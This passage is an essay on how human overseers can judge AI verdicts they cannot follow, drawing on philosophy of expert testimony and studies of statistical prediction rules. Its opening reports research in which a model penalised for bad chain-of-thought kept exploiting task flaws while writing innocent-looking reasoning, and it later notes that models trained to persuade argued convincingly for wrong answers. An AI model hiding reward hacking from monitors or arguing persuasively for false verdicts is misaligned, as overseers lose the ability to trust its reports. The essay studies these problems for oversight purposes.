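Developers can get the same effect by training the chain of thought itself. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* summarises research by Baker and colleagues in which a model penalised for bad reasoning in its text could go on exploiting flaws in its task while writing reasoning that looked harmless. A developer who wants to read a model's reasoning therefore has to be careful about rewarding reasoning that reads well.

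People may also trust visible reasoning because it resembles human thought. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues argue this in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), based on earlier studies rather than a new experiment. They think that text in which a system appears to reconsider its evidence makes the system look capable of taking over a decision. They add that such text increases deference only if people also believe the system knows more than they do. In one medical study they cite, an AI system's explanation contradicted known facts, and some participants concluded that "the model must know something I don't". In another, on diagnosing skin conditions, explanations made lay people more likely to follow wrong advice, while experienced physicians resisted it better. An overseer who cannot follow a model's research is in some ways closer to the lay people than to the physicians.

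Lack and colleagues conclude that people should be actively discouraged from asking models for reasons. That goes too far for research, because a model's reasons sometimes contain claims that people can check for themselves.

### Testimony and argument

Suppose the AI system that rejected the company's safety case adds that the company ran one of its main tests on an earlier version of the model. Researchers can check this. If it is true, they have found a gap in the evidence, even if the system reached its verdict in some other way and noticed the gap only when they asked for reasons.

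An explanation can be testimony about how the system reached its verdict, or an argument that the verdict is correct. Testimony is only as good as the system's honesty and self-knowledge. An argument is good if its premises are true and support its conclusion, regardless of where it came from. For example, Claude said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1. This was false as testimony, because the model did not carry the 1, but it is still a sound argument for the answer, since anyone who carries the 1 will also get 95. An explanation can also be accurate testimony but a poor argument. An AI assistant might truthfully report that a plan resembles projects that failed, but the team would have almost nothing to check without knowing which projects it meant or how the plan resembles them.

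A team that has checked a complete argument can act on it without deferring to the system. But to predict how the system will judge other cases, the team still needs to know what drives the system's verdicts. A system might give a sound reason for rejecting one safety case when it was really responding to the company's hesitant tone. It could then approve the next one because its tone is more confident.

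An overseer who checks every claim can still be misled by a selection of true ones. Some researchers are working on methods that would make AI systems produce arguments people can check more fully. On a fuzzy task, however, the hardest step is often deciding how much the true claims matter. Researchers can confirm that the company ran a test on the wrong version of the model but still not know whether this makes the safety case fail or only weakens it somewhat. If the system concludes that the case fails and cannot explain why the gap is so serious, they have to decide whether to trust its judgment on that step.

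## When is it reasonable to believe an expert whose reasoning you cannot follow?

People already take most of what they know from others. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, wrote that he believed smoking causes lung cancer without having the evidence for it. He had struggled so badly with first-year calculus that he doubted he could ever follow the evidence for relativity. He argued that such beliefs can still be rational. On his account, if you have good reasons to think that someone else has good reasons to believe something, then you have good reasons to believe it too, even if you can't understand the evidence.

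Scientists depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, whose teams examined more than two million pictures to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concluded that people who insisted on thinking everything through for themselves would have cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson may raise objections, but should let the expert judge whether they succeed, unless there is reason to think that the expert is biased, lying or giving in to pressure from colleagues.

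Hardwig also held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the physics collaboration, someone could account for each number. When an AI system gives an illegible verdict, the chain ends with the system, and perhaps nobody can confirm that it has good evidence. The overseer needs some other reason to think it does.

### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, objected to Hardwig's description of this trust as "blind", because a novice who does not share an expert's reasons may still have evidence about the expert. Goldman discussed five sources of such evidence for a novice choosing between two rival experts, and an overseer can look for the same kinds of evidence about an AI system.

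A novice who cannot check two experts' arguments may still notice that one expert answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered, and infer that the first knows more. Goldman warned that quick, smooth answers may only show skill at debating. The warning is more serious for language models, because training can reward them for convincing people. The models that Wen and colleagues trained gave consistent arguments for wrong answers. An AI system's arguments therefore help mainly where the overseer can check them.

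Other experts may agree. To find out how much a second opinion adds, Goldman compared how likely the agreement would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. For a claim *H* that experts *X* and *Y* both believe, the ratio is:

[P(*X* believes *H* | *H*) / P(*X* believes *H* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, *H*) / P(*Y* believes *H* | *X* does, not *H*)]

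The second bracket is what *Y* contributes. Suppose an AI reviewer rejects 80% of the safety arguments that fail and 40% of those that hold. If the overseer starts from even odds, a rejection raises the probability that the argument fails to two-thirds. If a second reviewer with the same accuracy and independent errors also rejects the argument, the probability rises to 80%. But if the second reviewer is a copy that repeats 95% of the first one's rejections, whether they are right or wrong, its agreement leaves the probability at two-thirds. Goldman's example of this kind of copying was a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes.

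In *When experts disagree*, Coady replies that Goldman's principle about such followers does not always hold. For instance, a follower's agreement might count as evidence if the follower had chosen the guru carefully, but copies of a model have not chosen each other. Kanke found that even different models from one company tend to rank ideas similarly. A second system's agreement is stronger evidence if it analyses the raw data without seeing the first system's conclusion, though the two may still share errors from similar training.

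Credentials are another source of evidence. Goldman treated them as another form of agreement, since the people who award a degree confirm that its holder has mastered what they consider fundamental. Benchmark scores play a similar role for AI systems. An exam covers only a small part of a subject, but it works for people because those who have learned that part have usually learned much of the rest. This is less safe to assume about AI models, some of which did well on general tests of AI agents but scored near chance on TASTE.

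A novice can also ask what an expert stands to gain. Goldman cited a comparison of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. An AI system's judgment may also be biased, because the company that trained it wants to sell its products and training may have taught the system to please people. If the system is biased towards approval, its rejection of a safety argument is stronger evidence than its approval. But the overseer has to know the direction of the bias, and a system with its own goals might be biased in a direction that nobody has thought to check.

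Goldman thought that an expert's track record might be the novice's best evidence. Novices can check parts of it without another expert's help, because some hard questions become easy with time. Most people in 2001 could not have worked out whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether there is one. If someone keeps getting such questions right, novices can infer that this person has some special way of knowing, even if they never learn what it is.

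Track records are easier to collect for AI systems than for people. A research team can test a system on a thousand old decisions whose results the system has not seen, while a juror cannot test an expert witness. This makes the track record the best of the five sources for judging an unexplained recommendation to switch experiments. It helps much less with judging a verdict that a safety argument fails, because people may never find out whether the verdict was right, or may find out only through a disaster.

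### How much weight should the verdict get?

An overseer with good evidence that a system is reliable will often still have their own opinion. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's verdict should replace a novice's own reasons, a view known as preemption. Jennifer Lackey defends the total evidence view, on which the verdict is one more reason, possibly a very strong one, to weigh with the others.

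The main argument for preemption is based on the authority's track record. Suppose an AI system picks the better of two experiments 80% of the time, the research team picks it 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 44% of cases, and the system will be right in about 73% of those. If the team sometimes follows its own opinion, it will do worse than if it always defers to the system, unless it can tell which disagreements it is right about.

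In *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, Hexsel defends a version of preemption from Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann. If an expert is better at weighing a piece of evidence and has already done so, a novice who counts it again will move away from the expert's more accurate estimate. Lackey suggested that novices could follow the expert except when they are sure the expert is wrong. Following Grundmann, Hexsel answers that laypeople are often sure of false things, sometimes because they know so little about the subject.

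The same numbers also support the total evidence view. When the system and the team agree, they are right about 86% of the time, but a team that ignored its own opinion would be 80% confident whether or not it agreed with the system. The difference might not matter for choosing an experiment, because the team would pick the same one either way. But a company that required 85% confidence before releasing a model would need to know whether its researchers agreed with the system.

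This argument depends on the team's opinion carrying some independent information. If the system has considered everything the team knows and weighed it better, the team's opinion adds nothing. Constantin and Grundmann make an exception for evidence that the novice has reason to think the expert ignored, so in practice the two views often lead to the same decision. For example, an AI assistant may have read every log of a project and still not know that a colleague mentioned a faulty machine over lunch. The team should take that remark into account on either view.

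Lackey also objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against experts who abuse their authority. One of her cases is a gynaecologist who sexually assaulted patients for 30 years. If such a doctor tells a patient that a procedure is standard, preemption seems to require her to believe him. Hexsel replies that the patient can reason that he "would say that anyway". An honest doctor and an abusive one would both call the procedure standard, so his assurance is no evidence that he is honest. She needs no medical knowledge to see this. An overseer can apply the same test to an AI reviewer. If the reviewer would approve a safety argument whether or not it was sound, its approval should not raise anyone's confidence in the argument.

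Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, argues that the usual objections to preemption are stronger when applied to AI. Users who know a system's success rate may assume that it has already considered their reasons. They may also find it hard to notice when a system that shapes what they read has misled them. And if they replace their own reasons with an unexplained output, they have no reasons left to examine. Lange adds that AI systems do not show hesitation or self-doubt when they are failing. This describes an image classifier better than a current language model, which can express hesitation, though not necessarily where it makes errors.

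Lange therefore proposes a total evidence view. The user should defer to the system unless the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated it, there is evidence of bias or repeated errors, a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees, or the user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. In any of these cases, the user should withhold or reconsider deference. Because deference is the default, the proposal is closer to preemption than its name suggests. Lange thinks that few current systems meet the standard, although some narrow medical imaging systems come close. The first exception would apply to a system that reviews safety arguments unless somebody had found a way to validate it on such arguments.

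### Can an AI system be an expert at all?

Some philosophers would reject the comparison between AI systems and experts. On Alvin Goldman's later account, as Lange describes it, an epistemic authority must have beliefs and be able to communicate reasons for its judgments. Rico Hauswald defends a functional account, on which an authority only has to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge. He argues that AI systems can meet this condition and calls those that do artificial epistemic authorities.

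*Experts or Authorities?* (2024) argues that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack, even when their predictions are highly accurate. On its account, however, a person who successfully integrates an AI system into their own thinking can form a hybrid expert with it. This offers little help with an illegible verdict, since a person who cannot follow the system's judgment seems to have integrated only its output.

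An overseer does not have to settle who is right. People learn the temperature from a thermometer, which has no beliefs or understanding. If an AI system lacks understanding, that may be a reason to expect it to fail on unfamiliar problems, where understanding would help most. But this is a prediction about its reliability, which the overseer can test in many areas.

### Reliability without insight

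Computational reliabilism is a theory of when people may believe the output of a computer process they cannot inspect. It builds on the older idea that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Someone can therefore be justified in believing a result without knowing how the computer reached it, much as doctors and courts have used statistical prediction rules that do not explain individual cases. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) applies the theory to people who make predictions with AI. The evidence for reliability includes past performance and the practices around the system, such as how its users check its validity for the task and whether it stays accurate after updates.

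The process may be more reliable on some cases than on others. Suppose a team has graded 100 of its assistant's recommendations and found 90 correct, including 76 of the 80 about experiment settings but only 14 of the 20 about whether to abandon a line of research. If the assistant now recommends abandoning a project, the team could cite its overall success rate of 90% or its 70% rate on decisions of this kind. The team could also look only at projects like this one, but then it might have just two or three cases. Philosophers call this the generality problem, in which any single judgment belongs to many classes with different success rates.

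Ferrario and colleagues recognise several of these limits. A measure of past performance applies to a particular task and dataset, needs ground truth, and can hide poor performance on a subgroup. It cannot show whether the system is right this time, and if people already had the correct answer, they would not need the system. An update may change the system enough to make its old record a poor guide.

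The choice of cases can matter a great deal, since a model's efficiency in TasteVal often varied widely between tasks. A team choosing experiments can at least keep grading the system on the team's own projects. But when a company wants a verdict on its most capable model yet, it has no earlier cases with a similar model, and the differences between the new model and the old ones may be what makes it dangerous.

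### When intuition deserves trust

When there is little track record to go on, an overseer can ask whether the judge has had a chance to become skilled. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who had spent much of his career showing how intuition fails, and Gary Klein, who had studied experts whose intuition works, expected to disagree but found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they argue that skilled intuition needs a regular environment, where the available cues predict what will happen, and a chance to learn those regularities through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

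Klein's side of the research includes a study of nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not describe how they did it, but researchers identified the cues by asking them about particular babies. Some of these cues had not appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. A hospital that ignored the nurses until they could explain themselves would have delayed treatment.

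Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After an interview he felt that he knew how well a candidate would do, but results from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value. The feeling persisted after he learned this, and he named it the illusion of validity. Kahneman and Klein concluded that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy, so an overseer should not give a verdict extra weight merely because an AI system sounds certain.

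These conditions concern how a judge learns, so they can plausibly apply to an AI system as well as a person. The recommendation to switch experiments could meet both. Small machine-learning experiments are regular enough for the best experts and models to beat weaker ones, and results arrive within hours or days. During training, a system could see the results of more experiments than a researcher runs in a lifetime. The overseer should still find out whether it did, because a model that has mostly read about experiments has had much less feedback than one that has chosen them and seen the results.

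The safety verdict is much less likely to meet the conditions. Nobody knows whether the signs of danger in today's models will also be signs of danger in much more capable ones. Clear feedback is also rare. Developers could give an AI reviewer plenty of quick feedback by training it on people's ratings of its reviews, but it would then be practising how to predict approval. But a system can practise finding statistical mistakes or leaked test questions on thousands of examples with known answers, so its intuition about those may deserve trust even if its overall verdict does not.

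### Is alignment research a cognitive island?

In some subjects, outsiders may have no way to find a reliable judge. Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a subject a cognitive island if only an expert in it can recognise another expert. This happens when outsiders cannot tell whether work in the subject succeeds, and no subject whose success they can judge depends on it. Aeronautical engineering is not an island, because anyone can see that planes rarely crash. Particle physics is not one either. Most people cannot judge it directly, but nuclear engineers rely on it and anyone can see that reactors work. Nguyen suggests that morality and aesthetics may be true islands.

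People on an island can still learn from others if they have some ability of their own. Nguyen describes an academic adviser who keeps raising arguments the student had not thought of and, after reflection, finds better than their own. The student then has reason to think the adviser knows more. But someone whose judgment is badly wrong will tend to choose advisers with similar faults and become more confident in their mistakes. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber, and it can happen to honest, careful people. Islands also make disputes hard to settle, because the two sides will choose different experts.

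Outsiders can partly judge alignment research. They can understand some of its results, such as the experiment that changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento. If a team claims to have a method for detecting deception, outsiders can ask the team to pick out models that someone has secretly trained to deceive. Alignment research is also linked to ordinary machine learning, which produces systems that plainly work.

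Those links are weakest where an overseer most needs them. A reactor would not work if the physics behind it were badly wrong, but a company can build a popular and capable model while being wrong about how it will behave in rare situations. Claims about whether a more capable model will remain safe are therefore close to being an island. Nguyen calls a near-island a "cognitive swamp". His example is high-end finance before the mortgage crash, when outsiders found it very hard to check what the experts were doing. The crash was a test everyone could understand, but it came too late to help them choose whom to trust. The experts in TASTE may have disagreed so often partly because they, too, lacked a clear test.

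A company could easily create a self-reinforcing echo chamber by training an AI reviewer on its own researchers' judgments, then taking the reviewer's frequent agreement with them as a sign that both are right. If the researchers share a mistaken assumption, the reviewer will probably have learned it. A critic with different assumptions could train another reviewer and get the opposite verdict, and neither side would have a reason to accept the other's.

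The company could instead look for the pattern in Nguyen's example of the adviser by recording each of the reviewer's objections that its researchers first rejected and later accepted. But a merely persuasive system would produce the same pattern, so the company should count only objections confirmed by new evidence, such as an experiment whose result the reviewer had predicted and the researchers had not.

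## What do prediction rules in medicine and the courts show about deferring?

Doctors, parole boards and admissions committees have faced a version of the overseer's choice for about a century. They receive a formula's prediction about a patient, prisoner or applicant, and can act on it or override it. Anyone can read the formula, but it contains no reasons specific to that person. Researchers have usually been able to learn the outcomes, so they can say how often deferring would have been right.

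### Meehl's comparison

The psychologist Paul Meehl defined the comparison in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. An expert and a formula predict the same thing about a person from the same information, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. The expert combines the information in their head, while the formula uses a fixed procedure, usually based on what happened in earlier cases. Meehl was comparing how the information was combined, not who collected it, so the formula could include a clinician's rating of a patient's mood.

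*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest study Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, only one committed another crime. Of the 25 with fewer than five, 19 did. Burgess then compared the score with the opinions of two prison psychiatrists on 1,000 men. The score was right in 86% of its predictions that a man would keep to his parole and 51% of its predictions that he would violate it. The corresponding figures were 85% and 30% for one psychiatrist, and 80% and 51% for the other. The psychiatrists could also call a case uncertain, whereas the score classified everyone.

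Experts look worse in a later parole study from Pennsylvania. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) report in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* that the parole board followed its interviewer's recommendation in all but one of 743 cases. About a quarter of the released prisoners failed within a year. The interviewers' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.06 with who failed, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using only the type of offence, the number of convictions and recent violations of prison rules reached 0.22. That is still a weak prediction, but it was better than those of the interviewers, to whom the board had deferred almost automatically.

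Two reviews later pooled the evidence. In *Clinical versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues analysed 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found formulas about 10% more accurate than experts on average. Depending on the analysis, formulas were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%. The result did not depend on how experienced the experts were. In *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reviewed 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found "somewhat greater accuracy" for statistical methods. According to Recht, 52% of the comparisons in that review's most rigorous group favoured the formula, 38% came out about even and 10% favoured the clinician.

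The formula is often only as accurate as the expert, but it is seldom less accurate. This is striking because the formula takes almost no time or money to use, while the expert may have trained for a decade.

### Diagnosis is less one-sided

The pattern does not hold everywhere in medicine. Sanders, Doust and Glasziou (2015), in *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules*, collected 31 studies in which doctors and a rule judged the same patients. They compared how many patients each method cleared of having the disease, and how many of those cleared patients had it. In 36 of 46 comparisons the rule and the doctors missed similar shares of disease, although in nine of these the rule cleared more people. The rule missed more in eight comparisons and less in two, but in those two it also raised more false alarms, so no rule beat the doctors on both measures.

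Some of these differences probably reflect caution more than skill. In one study of 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung, doctors cleared 67%, and 3.0% of those had a clot. A rule called PERC cleared only 24%, of whom 1.3% had one. Which is better depends on how the harm of missing clots compares with the harm of scanning thousands of healthy people. An AI reviewer that rejected nearly every safety argument would also miss very few dangerous models, and a company should not mistake this for good judgment.

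The evidence in the review is weak in places. Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In many studies, the doctors filled in a structured form before deciding, which may have made them more accurate than usual. The Ottawa rules for ankle injuries looked inefficient in two of three studies, but the doctors probably knew that patients could have an X-ray whatever they decided. In a separate randomised trial, doctors using their own judgment sent 99.6% of patients for an X-ray, compared with 79% under the rules.

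*The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) makes the more general objection that psychologists' studies compare the accuracy of predictions, and a more accurate prediction does not guarantee a better decision. A doctor has to choose a treatment as well as estimate a risk, and the studies don't show that requiring doctors to follow guidelines leads to better choices than leaving the decision to them.

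### Why simple rules win

Recht argues that under Meehl's conditions the formula beats the expert almost by definition. Suppose 70 of every 100 prisoners with the same recorded facts keep to their parole. Predicting success for all of them gets 70 right. An expert who knows only those facts and predicts failure for 30 of them will get about 58 right, because nothing in the facts shows which 30 to pick. Recht proves more generally that once people agree to score predictions by their average result, the best prediction for each group depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A formula based on past rates will do well if the future resembles the past, and an expert can beat it only by knowing something the recorded facts leave out.

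This explains why a good formula is hard to beat, but not why bad formulas also beat experts, as Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. A proper linear model multiplies each piece of information by the weight that best predicts the outcome, then adds up the results. An improper one gets its weights in some other way. Dawes tried equal weights, random weights and weights implied by an expert's own past judgments. In every case, someone still had to know whether each factor counted for or against, for example that higher grades are a good sign.

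The figures below are correlations with the true outcome in five studies that Dawes reports. The expert column gives the average for individual judges, some of whom were graduate students.

| What the judges predicted | Expert | Formula copied from the expert | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Student grades (Illinois judges) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
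| Student grades (Oregon judges) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Faculty ratings of students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values the experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

The second column of figures is the strangest. It shows a formula that only summarizes the expert's own habits predicting better than the expert.

In one of Dawes's examples, an admissions committee compares an applicant who has a test score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3 with another who has 680 and 3.7. Serious applicants score between 500 and 800 on the test and have averages between 3.0 and 4.0, so each number can be placed on a scale from 0 to 1. The first applicant gets 0.83 for the test and 0.30 for grades, a total of 1.13. The second gets 0.60 and 0.70, a total of 1.30, and wins. If a committee member happens to be thinking about test scores that afternoon and counts them double, the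 totals become 1.97 and 1.90 and the first applicant wins. Either weighting may be defensible, but a person who drifts between them will rank similar applicants differently for no good reason, while a formula applies the same weights every time.

Psychologists have put this into an equation called the lens model, which Yu and Kuncel (2020), in *Pushing the Limits for Judgmental Consistency*, use to explain hiring decisions. With *r* for the correlation between the expert's judgments and the outcome, it is:

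*r* = *G* × *E* × *S* + *C* × √((1 − *E*²)(1 − *S*²))

Here *G* is how closely the expert's weights match the best ones, *E* is how well the best formula predicts the outcome, and *S* is how consistently the expert applies their own weights. *C* measures what the expert knows that no weighting of the recorded facts would capture. Suppose an expert has nearly perfect weights (*G* = 0.95), moderate consistency (*S* = 0.7) and no extra knowledge, and the outcome is moderately predictable (*E* = 0.6). The expert's judgments then have a correlation with the outcome of 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.7, or about 0.40. A formula copied from this expert is perfectly consistent, so *S* becomes 1 and the correlation rises to 0.57. The expert would need a *C* of about 0.3 to match the formula. Yu and Kuncel report that *C* tends to be very low in practice.

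Yu and Kuncel also tested how much inconsistency harms expert judgment. Psychologists with doctorates had rated 847 candidates for management jobs on seven qualities and then given each an overall rating. Yu and Kuncel compared these overall ratings with two kinds of random formula. One used the same random weights for every candidate, while the other used new random weights for each. In two of the three datasets, the experts did no better than would be expected from weights that changed with each candidate. In the third, they reached only the low end of what fixed random weights achieved.

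Experts still contribute a great deal by deciding what to look at. In a study that Dawes describes, doctors examined tissue from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then fatal. They rated several features of each sample and gave an overall rating of severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the doctors' ratings of the separate features did predict survival, so the doctors had picked out useful features but had not combined them well.

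### Broken legs

Meehl's best-known example shows when to ignore a formula. An actuarial table gives a 90% chance that Professor Glotz will go to the cinema on Friday, but someone who knows he has just broken his leg should put the chance close to zero. Overriding the table is right here because its prediction didn't take the broken leg into account.

People tend to see too many cases as broken legs. Suppose a formula is right in 90 of 100 cases, and an overseer overrides it 12 times, correcting five of its ten mistakes but replacing seven correct answers with wrong ones. The number of correct answers falls to 88. When there are only two possible answers, overriding helps on average only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases the overseer picks out. Such cases become harder to find as the formula improves.

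Meehl held that "always the actuary will have the final word", even when an expert insists that a case is different. He would count how often such claims turn out to be right. If the expert's exceptions do worse than the actuarial table, he thought people should ignore them.

In the few settings that Dawes and colleagues found, experts who saw a formula's output and were free to adjust it did worse than the formula alone. In one experiment, people guessed which of two baseball players had won an award, after learning that the player whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. People who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who did not, apparently because they used the rule less. Both groups would have done better by always following the rule. A more encouraging study, summarised in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, found that counsellors who were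 poor predictors did as well as good ones once they had a prediction table.

The psychology department at the University of Oregon had adopted a cut-off score for applicants, and Dawes told the admissions committee that it would see only people above it. To test whether exceptions were worth making, he secretly passed on any applicant below the cut-off who seemed to have some special strength. His colleagues did not notice, and they rated none of these applicants highly enough to have a chance of admission. For every applicant below the cut-off with a special strength, there was another above it with a comparable one, so these strengths were not good reasons to override the score.

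Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied overrides at 15 companies that hired low-skilled service workers. A job test sorted applicants into green, yellow and red, and managers could still hire a yellow applicant when a green one was available. After the companies introduced the test, new workers stayed in the job about 15% longer. But managers who made more exceptions hired workers who left sooner. The researchers also found no sign that the exceptions were more productive, as they might have been if those managers were looking for something other than staying power.

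In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better, and seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked and to react less to dramatic recent events. An average over all the judges would have hidden this difference, so a laboratory that measures overrides should keep a separate record for each person who makes them.

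Medicine has some real broken-leg cases, where an expert has relevant information that the formula lacks. In two exceptions that Dawes and colleagues discuss, doctors who had examined the patients predicted better than a formula that used only the data on file. A later version of one of the formulas outperformed the doctors. An expert's advantage may therefore last only until somebody adds the missing information to the formula, which is a reason to record why the expert overrode it in each case.

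Obvious mistakes can also make people abandon a good rule. Dawes recalls a hospital that stopped using a formula for telling psychosis from neurosis because the formula made obvious errors, although no one had ever found a clinician who did better. People forgive an expert's errors more easily because they usually come with a sensible explanation, while a formula's errors often look stupid, as when it ignores a broken leg.

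### Does adding a person help?

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination outperformed people alone but did worse than the better of the two. Adding AI improved results when people were better at the task, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. The losses came mainly in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

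Comparing a human-AI combination with the better of the two alone is a demanding test, because an overseer often does not know in advance which is stronger. A combination that does slightly worse than the better judge may still be a sensible way to guard against picking the wrong one. The experiments also date from 2020 to 2023, and the AI in many of them was far weaker than today's. If the pattern holds, however, as AI gets stronger, people will make more decisions worse by adjusting its verdict. Human review can still serve other purposes, such as stopping an action that would be catastrophic if the system were wrong.

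### Opaque models in hospitals

The formulas discussed so far are short enough to fit on an index card. Hospitals now also use neural networks whose workings nobody can read, and their experience with these is closer to that of a person overseeing an AI whose conclusions they cannot follow.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening shows how such a system can earn trust. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on the trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary screening by two radiologists or to screening with AI. The AI system scored each scan for risk, so that one radiologist could read most scans and two could read the most suspicious ones. It also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, without showing them how it had weighed what was there. Screening with AI found 80.5% of the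 cancers, compared with 73.8% for ordinary screening, and raised no more false alarms. Interim results had already shown that using AI cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

Some cancers found at screening might never have caused harm, so finding more of them is not enough to show a benefit. The trial therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings. These were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial gives good evidence that the AI did not make screening worse and weaker evidence that it made women safer. Nobody had to understand the network to obtain this evidence, which applies to the whole arrangement tested, including the radiologists' freedom to disagree.

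A past record can be much less reliable than a trial. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network gave the most accurate predictions, but a simpler, readable model trained on the same data had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death from pneumonia. Asthma patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals had been sending them straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved many of them. A hospital that followed the model and sent them home would have withheld the treatment that made them low-risk.

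The researchers assumed that the network had probably learned the same thing. They could have corrected for asthma, but they decided not to use the network because it might contain other patterns like this one that they could not see. Testing it on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because those patients had received the same care, and the network's predictions were accurate as long as nobody acted on them.

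The same thing could happen in a laboratory. Suppose an AI system rates a certain kind of project as safe to leave to junior staff because such projects have nearly always succeeded. If they succeeded because senior researchers kept rescuing them, the past record would support the rating, but more projects could fail once the laboratory followed it and left them to junior staff.

Models can also fail when they are used on new patients. Hundreds of American hospitals had adopted a model from Epic, a medical records software company, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. Given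 one patient with sepsis and one without, it scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The company had reported between 76% and 83%. The hospitals had treated the developer's figures as a track record, though nobody outside the company had tested whether they held for other patients.

### What carries over to research verdicts

The machines that usually beat the experts were fixed formulas, so their record doesn't by itself support deferring to AI. A language model that recommends dropping a project is more like Meehl's clinician. It weighs many things at once, can't fully explain how, and may weigh them differently next time. In TASTE, the models were sensitive to the order of the proposals, which is the same kind of inconsistency that made human experts less accurate. Meehl's results give no reason to prefer one intuitive judge over another without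 comparing their scores.

Prediction rules suggest a test that a team could try. It could have people or models rate a few hundred past recommendations on simple features, such as how noisy the results were and how much computing time remained, then fit a formula that predicts the AI system's verdicts from those ratings. If the formula predicts which recommendations turned out well about as accurately as the system does, the team can use the formula and see what its predictions are based on. If the system does clearly better, the gap is an estimate of how much accuracy its unstated judgment adds. Researchers could run the same test on their own verdicts, and may find that a formula does as well or better.

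The recommendation to switch experiments suits this treatment fairly well, because such choices come up often and have results. They are less uniform than parole cases, though, and Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers. Whether to stop an experiment is such a question, but what to do instead is open-ended, and he thought expertise was indispensable for open-ended questions.

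Missing outcomes are a harder problem. If a judge detains a defendant, nobody learns whether the defendant would have fled, and if a team drops a project, nobody learns whether it would have worked. Dawes adds that acting on a prediction can make it come true. A waiter who expects a poor tip may give worse service and then get one. A team that believes in a project will give it more time and its best people. Kanke avoided part of this problem by testing every proposed experiment. A laboratory could do the same with less work by continuing a random few of the projects that its AI system recommends stopping.

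Even a good track record goes out of date. Recht notes that statistical rules quickly lose accuracy as the population changes, and that technology companies retrain theirs constantly, while medical risk scores may stay the same for decades. An AI system's record also goes out of date when updates change the system making the judgments.

The verdict on the company's safety argument meets almost none of Meehl's conditions. Even a good average would be little comfort if the one mistake were a disaster. For decisions without a measurable outcome, Dawes suggested letting people choose what matters, having experts rate each part separately, and adding up the ratings with equal weights. Denver chose a new police bullet this way in the 1970s. Officials decided that stopping power, the risk of serious injury and the danger to bystanders mattered, and ballistics experts rated the bullets on each. The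 chosen bullet was better on all three than the one the police were using.

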